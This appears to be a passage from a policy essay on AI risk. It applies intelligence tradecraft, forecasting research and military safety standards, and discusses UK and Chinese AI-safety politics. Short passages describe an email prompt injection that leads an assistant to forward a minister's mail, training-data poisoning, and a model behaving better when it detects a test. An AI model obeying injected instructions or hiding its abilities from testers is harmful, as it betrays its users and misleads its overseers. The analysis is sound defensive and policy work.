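Cooperation under the 2026 order is voluntary, as it was under Inman's system of review, and the NSA again probably knows things about hacking that outsiders don't. But in the 1970s a professor could check the government's work without expensive equipment and publish the result. Few universities today can afford to train a frontier model, and the companies that can afford it have commercial reasons to disclose little. If the NSA sets its threshold for dangerous models in the wrong place, the people best able to notice will mostly be its own staff and the developers whose models it tests.

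## Intelligence analysis methods applied to AI risk

People who join AI policy from the intelligence agencies have usually learned analytic tradecraft, the profession's rules and techniques for reaching and stating judgments under uncertainty. Defenders of recruiting them say this is one of the skills the field lacked. It is useful in AI policy because much of the debate concerns events that have never happened and governments that hide what they do.

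### Stating likelihood and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that issued the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on that wording. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

Modern standards try to prevent this by giving each word a range of probabilities. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007 and rewrote as *Analytic Standards* (2015). British Defence Intelligence developed a similar yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, published the current version in *Explaining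 Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
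| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales do not quite match, so the same estimate can sound reassuring on one and like a warning on the other. An analyst who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a foreign agency has stolen a laboratory's model would call this "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

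Both systems separate likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that estimate is and so how easily new information could change it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both give it a 50 percent chance of landing heads, the first with high confidence and the second with low confidence. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that China will probably do this" leaves the reader unsure which one "high" describes.

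Most of the American directive concerns how analysts reason. They have to separate information from assumptions and judgments, consider other explanations, say what future evidence would change their minds, and explain any change from earlier assessments. Their work also must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy". A policy memo that mentions China because doing so helps get meetings would break that rule. Think tanks and advocacy groups don't have to follow it, and a former analyst who joins one will have to make recommendations as part of the job.

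Agencies don't always follow their own rules. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage had used the directive's framework, which he found restrictive and cumbersome. He thought the best analysis often reached officials in an email or a phone call. ODNI also has reviewers score finished reports against the standards, but the philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned in *The ODNI Rating Scale* (2019) whether different reviewers would agree on the scores and whether a high score means good analysis.

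### Techniques for testing a judgment

In a **key assumptions check**, a group lists everything that must be true for its conclusion to hold, including unstated assumptions, and then challenges each item. A 2009 US government manual illustrates this with the snipers who killed ten people around Washington in 2002. The killers were two Black men in a blue Chevrolet, but investigators and the press had assumed a lone white man in a white van.

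The case for racing China to AGI depends on at least four assumptions: that AGI is near, that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage, that Beijing is trying to build it, and that the winner will be able to control it. The fourth matters because building AGI first would not protect anyone if nobody could control it.

In intelligence work, a **red team** reasons as a particular adversary would, with that adversary's information, fears and habits, while at an AI company it attacks the company's own model to find faults. Either kind is useful only if its members are free to reach unwelcome conclusions and someone with authority has to respond to what they find.

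**Warning indicators** are events that analysts choose in advance as signs that a feared development has begun. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A good indicator is likely to appear if the feared development is under way and unlikely to appear otherwise. Silence from Chinese AI laboratories would be a weaker sign than silence from physicists in 1942, because companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

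The best-known technique for weighing explanations is **analysis of competing hypotheses**, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter the tendency to pick a favorite explanation early and collect support for it. Slightly condensed, his steps are:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with people who disagree.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but doesn't.
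3. Draw a matrix and take one piece of evidence at a time, asking how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Set aside evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis, and favor the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and what future events would change the answer.

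### A worked example: what Beijing wants from AI

Three hypotheses cover most of the argument about China's aims. Beijing may be running an open, centralized race to AGI. It may be promoting diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, while private companies pursue AGI on their own. Or it may be using a public policy of diffusion to hide a secret AGI program. The evidence is described earlier, in the discussion of chip export controls.

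| Evidence | Open race | Diffusion | Hidden program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official plans stress industrial use and barely mention AGI | Against | Fits | Fits |
| The state has made no concerted effort to take central control of computing power | Strongly against | Fits | Weakly against |
| Leading Chinese AI companies have far less money than American ones | Against | Fits | Fits |
| The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI | Fits | Fits | Fits |
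| The government wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The Chinese military wants American chips | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last three rows do not help to choose between the hypotheses, although people often cite such facts as proof of a race. A government pursuing diffusion would also want to lead in AI, and its army would also want good chips. The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 says that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That could also be true under any of the three hypotheses, so it does not show that China is racing to AGI.

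Official plans are evidence against an open race, but they cannot distinguish diffusion from a hidden program, because a government with a secret program would publish the same plans. Heuer's rule of favoring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it also makes it too easy to favor the hidden program. A well-run secret program leaves little evidence of any kind, so there will seldom be much evidence against that hypothesis.

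Bayes' rule makes the comparison more exact. An analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies each one by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. In the example below, the evidence is the lack of central control over computing power, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of this evidence if true | Product | After |
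|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 15% | 10% | 0.015 | 2% |
| Diffusion | 65% | 90% | 0.585 | 84% |
| Hidden program | 20% | 50% | 0.100 | 14% |

The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives the last column. The probability of an open race falls almost to zero, while the hidden program becomes only somewhat less likely.

The result for the hidden program depends on the 50 percent figure, which assumes that such a program would probably need to take over computing power in a way outsiders could see. If Beijing could run it on a few unmarked data centers, that figure might be 90 percent. The same calculation would then give diffusion 75 percent and the hidden program 23 percent, slightly above its starting probability. The most useful research would therefore examine how much computing power a secret program needs and whether anyone could hide it, while another reading of Chinese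 policy documents would add little.

Using the first set of numbers, an American analyst would write that Beijing is very likely pursuing diffusion. The analyst would add in a separate sentence that confidence is low, because the evidence is mostly public and the estimate depends heavily on one assumption.

### Published assessments of AI and hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied these standards in three public assessments of AI. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared in January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The minister Pat McFadden presented the second as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) covers the period to 2028. All three draw on classified intelligence as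 well as industry, academic and public sources, so readers get the judgments without most of the evidence.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports another of the centre's judgments, made in June 2026, on old, unpatched software. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports one on ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), from the centre's annual report that November.

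| Date | Judgment | Term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | Almost certainly | 95% or more |
| January 2024 | Attackers will put more advanced uses of AI into practice before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defenses lag | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
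| June 2026 | By 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws at scale across critical infrastructure | Likely | 55–75% |
| November 2026 | AI-powered ransomware will hit critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

The NCSC did several things well in its 2024 assessment. It separated the most capable states from ordinary criminals and novices, and estimated how much AI would help each group at different stages of an attack. It expected novices to gain most in tricking people into giving up passwords, though from a low base. It also stated its main assumption, that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the period, and said readers should keep that assumption under review.

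The NCSC assessment also had weaknesses. In its table of benefits, the malware entry for the most capable states is a "realistic possibility of uplift", which is a probability, while the other entries give the size of the uplift. The NCSC chose an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively, but this is a poor indicator because such an increase could have many other causes. The first judgment in the table is also hard to score, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

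According to PHIA, analysts following British standards should explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. The 2025 assessment says it builds on the one from 2024, but it doesn't report which of the earlier forecasts came true. That record would have been useful because the subject was changing quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. That barely fits the judgment that skilled people would have to stay involved. The 2025 assessment did warn that "technical surprise is likely", and in December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

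The careful wording also tends to be lost when assessments are presented to the public. In a headline, an event that the NCSC had called highly likely became one that Britain "must expect". The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, planned to say in a speech that "we know that China highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure, which presents the same claim as both known and probable.

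These assessments count somewhat against the securitization criticism. They come from an intelligence agency whose public warnings now give China more prominence, but they don't urge Britain to win a race. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want. In 2025 the NCSC warned that developers might put fast releases ahead of security, a worry that AI risk researchers share.

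AI companies have begun to write comparable documents about their own models. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the people using it in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It set out the possible routes and the arguments against each, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. The explicit argument and outside challenge resemble good tradecraft. But "very low" matches no term on either government's scale, so readers can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

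### Experiments on the methods

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses has done poorly in controlled tests. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using statistics about the tribes' characteristics. The problem had a known mathematical answer. Half the analysts had just learned Heuer's method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate.

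Simple arithmetic helped far more. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent. Correcting these and then combining several analysts' answers reduced the average error by 61 percent.

Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) studied how 50 analysts worked through a similar problem. Those trained in the method often skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgments less consistent. In an earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), the method reduced that bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis.

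The Beijing matrix suggests one reason. A matrix entry of "fits" could stand for a 50 percent or a 90 percent chance of seeing the evidence, and that difference changed the result. Heuer's method looks mainly for contradictions, so it discards information about how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. The experiments leave its defenders without much evidence that it improves accuracy, though they can fairly answer that a puzzle with exact statistics is unlike real intelligence work, where the main danger is forgetting a hypothesis altogether. An AI policy group could reasonably use the matrix to organize a discussion but should not treat the totals as a result.

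Forecasting tournaments have a better record. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Jason Matheny later directed, paid five university-based teams to forecast the answers to about 500 questions about world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²), so lower is better.

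The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It beat the combined forecast of IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what helped. Less than an hour of training in how to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. Working in teams also helped. The best 2 percent each year, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed good the next year, which luck alone would not explain.

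A 2013 *Washington Post* column popularized the claim that superforecasters in the tournament beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30 percent. Seth Goldstein and colleagues (2015) later found a similar figure, but they compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with prices in a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. That market had few active traders, and markets of this kind often do worse than a well-weighted average. A review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) noted that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The safer conclusion is that a good way of combining public-source forecasts can beat a thinly used market of people with clearances. The comparison doesn't show that secrets are useless or that superforecasters are individually better than analysts.

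Professional analysts can also forecast well. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit whose analysts had given numerical probabilities. The forecasts were well calibrated, and their main fault was underconfidence. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded more than 800,000 forecasts from the IARPA tournament to a few broad categories like those in Directive 203. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This suggests that numerical probabilities are worth using, and it counts against the British argument that percentages would give a false impression of precision.

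An intelligence agency deserves credit for funding the tournament. But the winning methods came from academics, and most of the people who used them had no security career, so an AI organization can adopt them without hiring former officials.

### Iraq in 2002 and Team B in 1976

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate, prepared in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program. National Intelligence University lists this estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require in 2004 that someone evaluate the agencies' tradecraft, and Directive 203 followed in 2007.

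Much of the evidence on Iraq's weapons fitted competing hypotheses. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors, either because he was hiding weapons or because he did not want Iran to learn that he had none. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories came mostly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence handled and who later admitted lying. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that analysts had based judgments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward.

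People disagree about how much political pressure affected the analysis. The Senate committee and a presidential commission found no evidence that officials had made analysts change their conclusions, although some Democratic senators thought the inquiry had defined pressure too narrowly. The commission did find that analysts worked in an atmosphere that discouraged skepticism. The version the government published before the war also left out many of the doubts in the secret one. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better methods would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion, because the available evidence pointed toward weapons.

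Formal standards haven't ended such disputes. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council soon after the council contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Her office said she was removing politics from intelligence, and critics said she was punishing an honest assessment.

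The Team B exercise of 1976 shows how an attempt to challenge a consensus can go wrong. Critics of détente thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the same secret data its own analysts used. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was chosen because its members took a darker view of the threat than the agencies did, so this red team could give only one kind of answer. No other panel looked for reasons to think that the CIA was overestimating the Soviets.

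One passage in Team B's report discussed ways of detecting submarines without using sound. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed such a system, but suggested that it might have, since it was hard to explain why it hadn't. If a search has a 60 percent chance of finding a system that exists, finding nothing should cut the odds that the system exists to 40 percent of what they were. Team B also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Pipes maintained that his panel had been right about Soviet doctrine, and some evidence from Soviet archives supports him on the military's plans to fight a nuclear war, but the panel overstated what the Soviets could build.

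Anyone who argues that China must be hiding an AGI program because it shows no sign of one is reasoning as Team B did. The hypothesis belongs in the matrix, but a search that finds nothing is at least weak evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a program if one existed.

### Applying the methods to AI

Forecasters need base rates, and for AGI there are hardly any. Most questions in the IARPA tournament were about events less than a year away, and Tetlock's earlier research suggested that expert political forecasts do little better than chance about five years out. The best forecasters also have a record of underestimating AI. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave about a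 2 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts in the field gave about 9 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025.

The official scales are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. In the same tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A British analyst would have to call both a "remote chance", though one is about eight times the other. With a world population of eight billion, the two estimates correspond to about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. AI risk assessments therefore need finer categories or numbers, even rough ones, for low probabilities.

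Some AI risks, such as accidents, have no adversary. Tradecraft developed for rival states directs attention to what an adversary intends and is trying to hide. Assumption checks, indicators and rules for stating uncertainty work just as well for accidents, but a red team that imagines a hostile government does not. Engineers who investigate crashes and reactor failures may have more to teach about accidents than former intelligence officers do.

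Intelligence experience is relevant if an AI model behaves better when it detects a test, because testers then have to evaluate evidence that may be misleading. The CIA handled a comparable case badly. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected in 1964, and some officers suspected that Moscow had sent him to deceive them. They took the errors in his story as proof and explained away the accurate parts as bait. The agency locked him up for more than three years before it decided that he was genuine. Testers who suspect a model of hiding its abilities could avoid the same mistake by writing down beforehand which results would show that they were wrong.

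## Risks and people that a security framing leaves out

Engineers who work on reactors, aircraft and weapons have long-established methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Heidy Khlaaf, who comes from that field, and Sarah Myers West argued in an April 2025 paper for the AI Now Institute that AI policy is abandoning those methods in the name of national security. They argued that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse to put AI into military systems at levels of risk that nuclear and military engineers would reject.

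### How an arms race can loosen the rules

Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, approved of its use, and later became a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He wanted designers to aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. He also thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide whether the public should bear them. In his view, a society that let its technical experts make that decision was behaving like an autocracy.

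Nobody has settled on such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use their own judgments instead, and that the arms race biases those judgments. If officials count fast adoption as a victory over China, almost any failure rate can seem acceptable.

They also accuse the AI field of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing engineers' terms and changing what they mean. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Society sets the threshold first, and the safety case shows whether the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to help set the threshold, so the company that builds the system also decides how safe it has to be. General benchmarks have a similar fault. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft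 design against particular requirements, but AI developers offer scores on general tasks as evidence that a model is ready for military work.

Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate generative AI. It measured general capabilities rather than starting from established military safety practice. A new office for rapid experimentation followed it. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

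### What a military standard requires

Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep standards such as MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. "Catastrophic" covers a death or permanent total disability. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in the hospital, "marginal" covers an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, and "negligible" covers anything less. The current edition combines severity with probability, using its suggested numerical values.

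| Chance over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable (1% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an army uses a language model to translate intercepted phone calls, and a mistranslation could lead it to bomb the wrong house. The result would be catastrophic. If engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of such a strike over the system's life, the risk is high. Having a person check every translation might cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, but the risk would still be serious. It would be medium only if the chance fell below one in a million, and low only if the engineers removed the hazard. The paper criticizes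 Israel for a similar practice, using AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza although such models are known to do poorly in Arabic.

A program with a high risk rating can still go ahead, but Pentagon rules require the service's top acquisition official to accept the risk. A program manager can accept a medium risk. An official in a hurry can still field a dangerous system, but must sign to accept the risk.

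Showing that a system meets a strict threshold also takes far more testing than a benchmark of a few hundred exam questions provides. The paper reproduces a related scale, the safety integrity levels, on which a system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To show this with 95 percent confidence from tests alone, engineers need about 30,000 realistic trials without failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

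Applying the standard to AI is harder than the paper suggests. Software failure rates are difficult to estimate, so MIL-STD-882 also sets how closely engineers must inspect software. Software that controls something dangerous without human supervision gets the closest inspection, and engineers have to analyze its design and code. A language model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can inspect in that way. Following the standard strictly might therefore mean keeping such models out of the most dangerous jobs, and Khlaaf and Myers West would probably accept that.

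The severity scale is also too short for the risks that concern AI risk researchers. Its top category, "catastrophic", begins at one death, so a bomb dropped on the wrong house and a loss of control that killed millions would fall in the same category.

The paper is least convincing where it treats fear of human extinction as a reason for looser thresholds, because by Starr's numbers that fear should make them stricter. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI. Spread over 78 years, that is a risk to each person of about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within Starr's upper limit but far above his design target. The median AI expert's 3 percent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, well over the limit. Someone who believes either figure has reason to demand more caution, unless they also think a Chinese victory would be about as bad as extinction.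 Their reason for looser thresholds would then be their belief about China rather than their fear of extinction.

The evidence about causes is thin too. The paper shows that AI companies redefined the terms and that the Pentagon moved fast, but companies would have liked lighter testing even without competition from China. The paper also calls many claims about AI capabilities speculative, and some of those claims have since become easier to verify. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

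The paper recommends keeping the military's own safety standards and testing methods, and this remedy is its most important part for the argument about national security veterans. In the AI Now Institute's announcement, Khlaaf blamed "AI labs and technologists" for the push to adopt military AI. Weapons testers and strategists both have national security experience, but a former tester would be her natural ally, because a test engineer's habits could slow deployment that a former strategist might want to speed up. One of the articles the paper cites for the arms race argument is by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former Marine intelligence officer who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

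### Weaknesses in the models themselves

"AI security" can mean preventing theft from AI labs, using AI to attack or defend computer networks, or making AI systems hard to fool. Aschenbrenner's security warnings were mostly about theft. Some people who work on fooling and protecting AI models worry that a preoccupation with Chinese spies will draw attention away from flaws that remain even if nobody steals anything.

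Suppose a ministry gives an AI assistant access to its email. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the minister's last ten emails to an outside address. The assistant may obey, because it has no dependable way to tell its owner's instructions from text it was only supposed to read. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but the developer of a language model may have to retrain it, limit what it can do, or accept the risk.

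Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), looked at image collections stored as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that such weaknesses can reach the military because it uses commercial models, or models closely related to them.

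Guarding the laboratories does little against either attack. The two kinds of security do overlap, because a thief with a copy of a model can search it for weaknesses at leisure. But no one has shown that concern about theft has reduced spending on flaws in the models themselves. DARPA announced a program to protect AI from deception in 2019, and Rathbun's warning came from inside the Navy. If the AI risk field neglects these flaws, its own focus on the theft of the most advanced models explains the neglect at least as well as veterans' influence does.

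### The British institute's new name

Britain offers the clearest case of a security framing that narrowed an official agenda. In November 2023 the Conservative government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. National security experts were among the taskforce's advisers and stayed on to advise the institute.

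On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would also work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

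In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the minister responsible wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks (Kyle, 2025). He said other programs in his department were dealing with bias, including a fund for projects that tackle discrimination.

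Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may describe what the staff did, but it doesn't fit the launch announcement, which included bias in the institute's remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned".

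Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit, although the press release did not mention it. Ten days after the release, Kyle warned in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's later work supports him. Its research areas include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), human control, influence on people's opinions and the resilience of society. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI invites proposals for preventing harm from misaligned systems, a kind of harm that involves no foreign enemy.

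In Britain, then, the security label still covered the AI risk field's original worry but excluded unfair treatment by AI, such as a hiring system that marks down women or a loan system that marks down an ethnic minority. The department's fund may help with such cases, but it isn't a public body that tests the most advanced models for them.

Kyle, an elected politician, made this change with the support of Hogarth, a technology investor. Pressure from Washington is a more likely cause than the influence of national security veterans. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks with the American administration's dislike of caution about AI. Days before Munich, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing suggests a connection but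 doesn't show that Kyle renamed the institute to please the Americans.

### How the framing is received in China

If American and British talk of security puts off Chinese readers, their responses to Western writing on AI should reflect that. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Calvin Duff examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* (a scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence) and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He estimated that coverage of each of the last two reached more than a million readers.

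The coverage was mostly respectful, and 85 percent of the sources took no position for or against the essays. Competition between China and the United States is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those covering Amodei's essay did. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A financial news service published nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks that editors probably censored themselves, and that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

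Advocates in Washington add China to warnings about AI so that officials will listen. Chinese editors remove the references to China, perhaps so that they can publish the warnings safely, but keep the part about losing control of AI. The race framing therefore does less damage among these readers than critics might expect, because many of them never see it. This is only limited reassurance, because we can infer little about what readers thought from an article that takes no position, and Chinese officials can also read the original essays, which are freely available in the country.

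Chinese editors have less power to soften an American government document, such as the action plan that Samm Sacks heard a complaint about in Shanghai in 2025. But Chinese leaders said more about AI safety over the following year. Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" for the first known time at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought leaders cared more about safety because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Sacks, who returned for the 2026 conference, attended sessions on whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots need identity cards.

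American talk of an AI race evidently did not end discussion of AI safety in China. It may still have weakened the advocates of safety guardrails whom Sacks heard about, though nobody can know how strong their position would have been without it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed hawkish attitudes in both countries and the Trump administration's preference for opportunity over safety among the obstacles to American engagement with China's AI safety body. The British renaming probably mattered much less in China, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

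Some national security veterans have gone to China to argue for cooperation. In April 2026 Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had twice served on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, visited Shanghai and Beijing with the researcher Karson Elmgren. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how they made the case for joint work on loss of control. Kelly presented a way to spot early signs of it, adapted from the warning methods that intelligence agencies use. Kelly and Beall's security backgrounds didn't prevent them from treating loss of control as a danger that both countries share, though they don't represent their whole profession.

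### Whether a narrower agenda lasts longer

Defenders of the security framing can reply that only a narrow agenda survives changes of government, though the record on this is mixed. If they are right, policymakers may have had to drop bias from the agenda to keep anything on it.

| Policy or program | Framing | What happened when governments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | Broad, from discrimination to weapons | Trump revoked it within hours of taking office |
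| Biden's 2024 security memorandum, NSM-25 | National security | It lasted until June 2026, when another security memorandum replaced it |
| Chip export controls | National security | Trump's officials loosened them within months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Safety | It survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Broad until February 2025 | It survived the 2024 election with its old name and remit |
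| Private US–China research dialogues | Shared safety | They continued |

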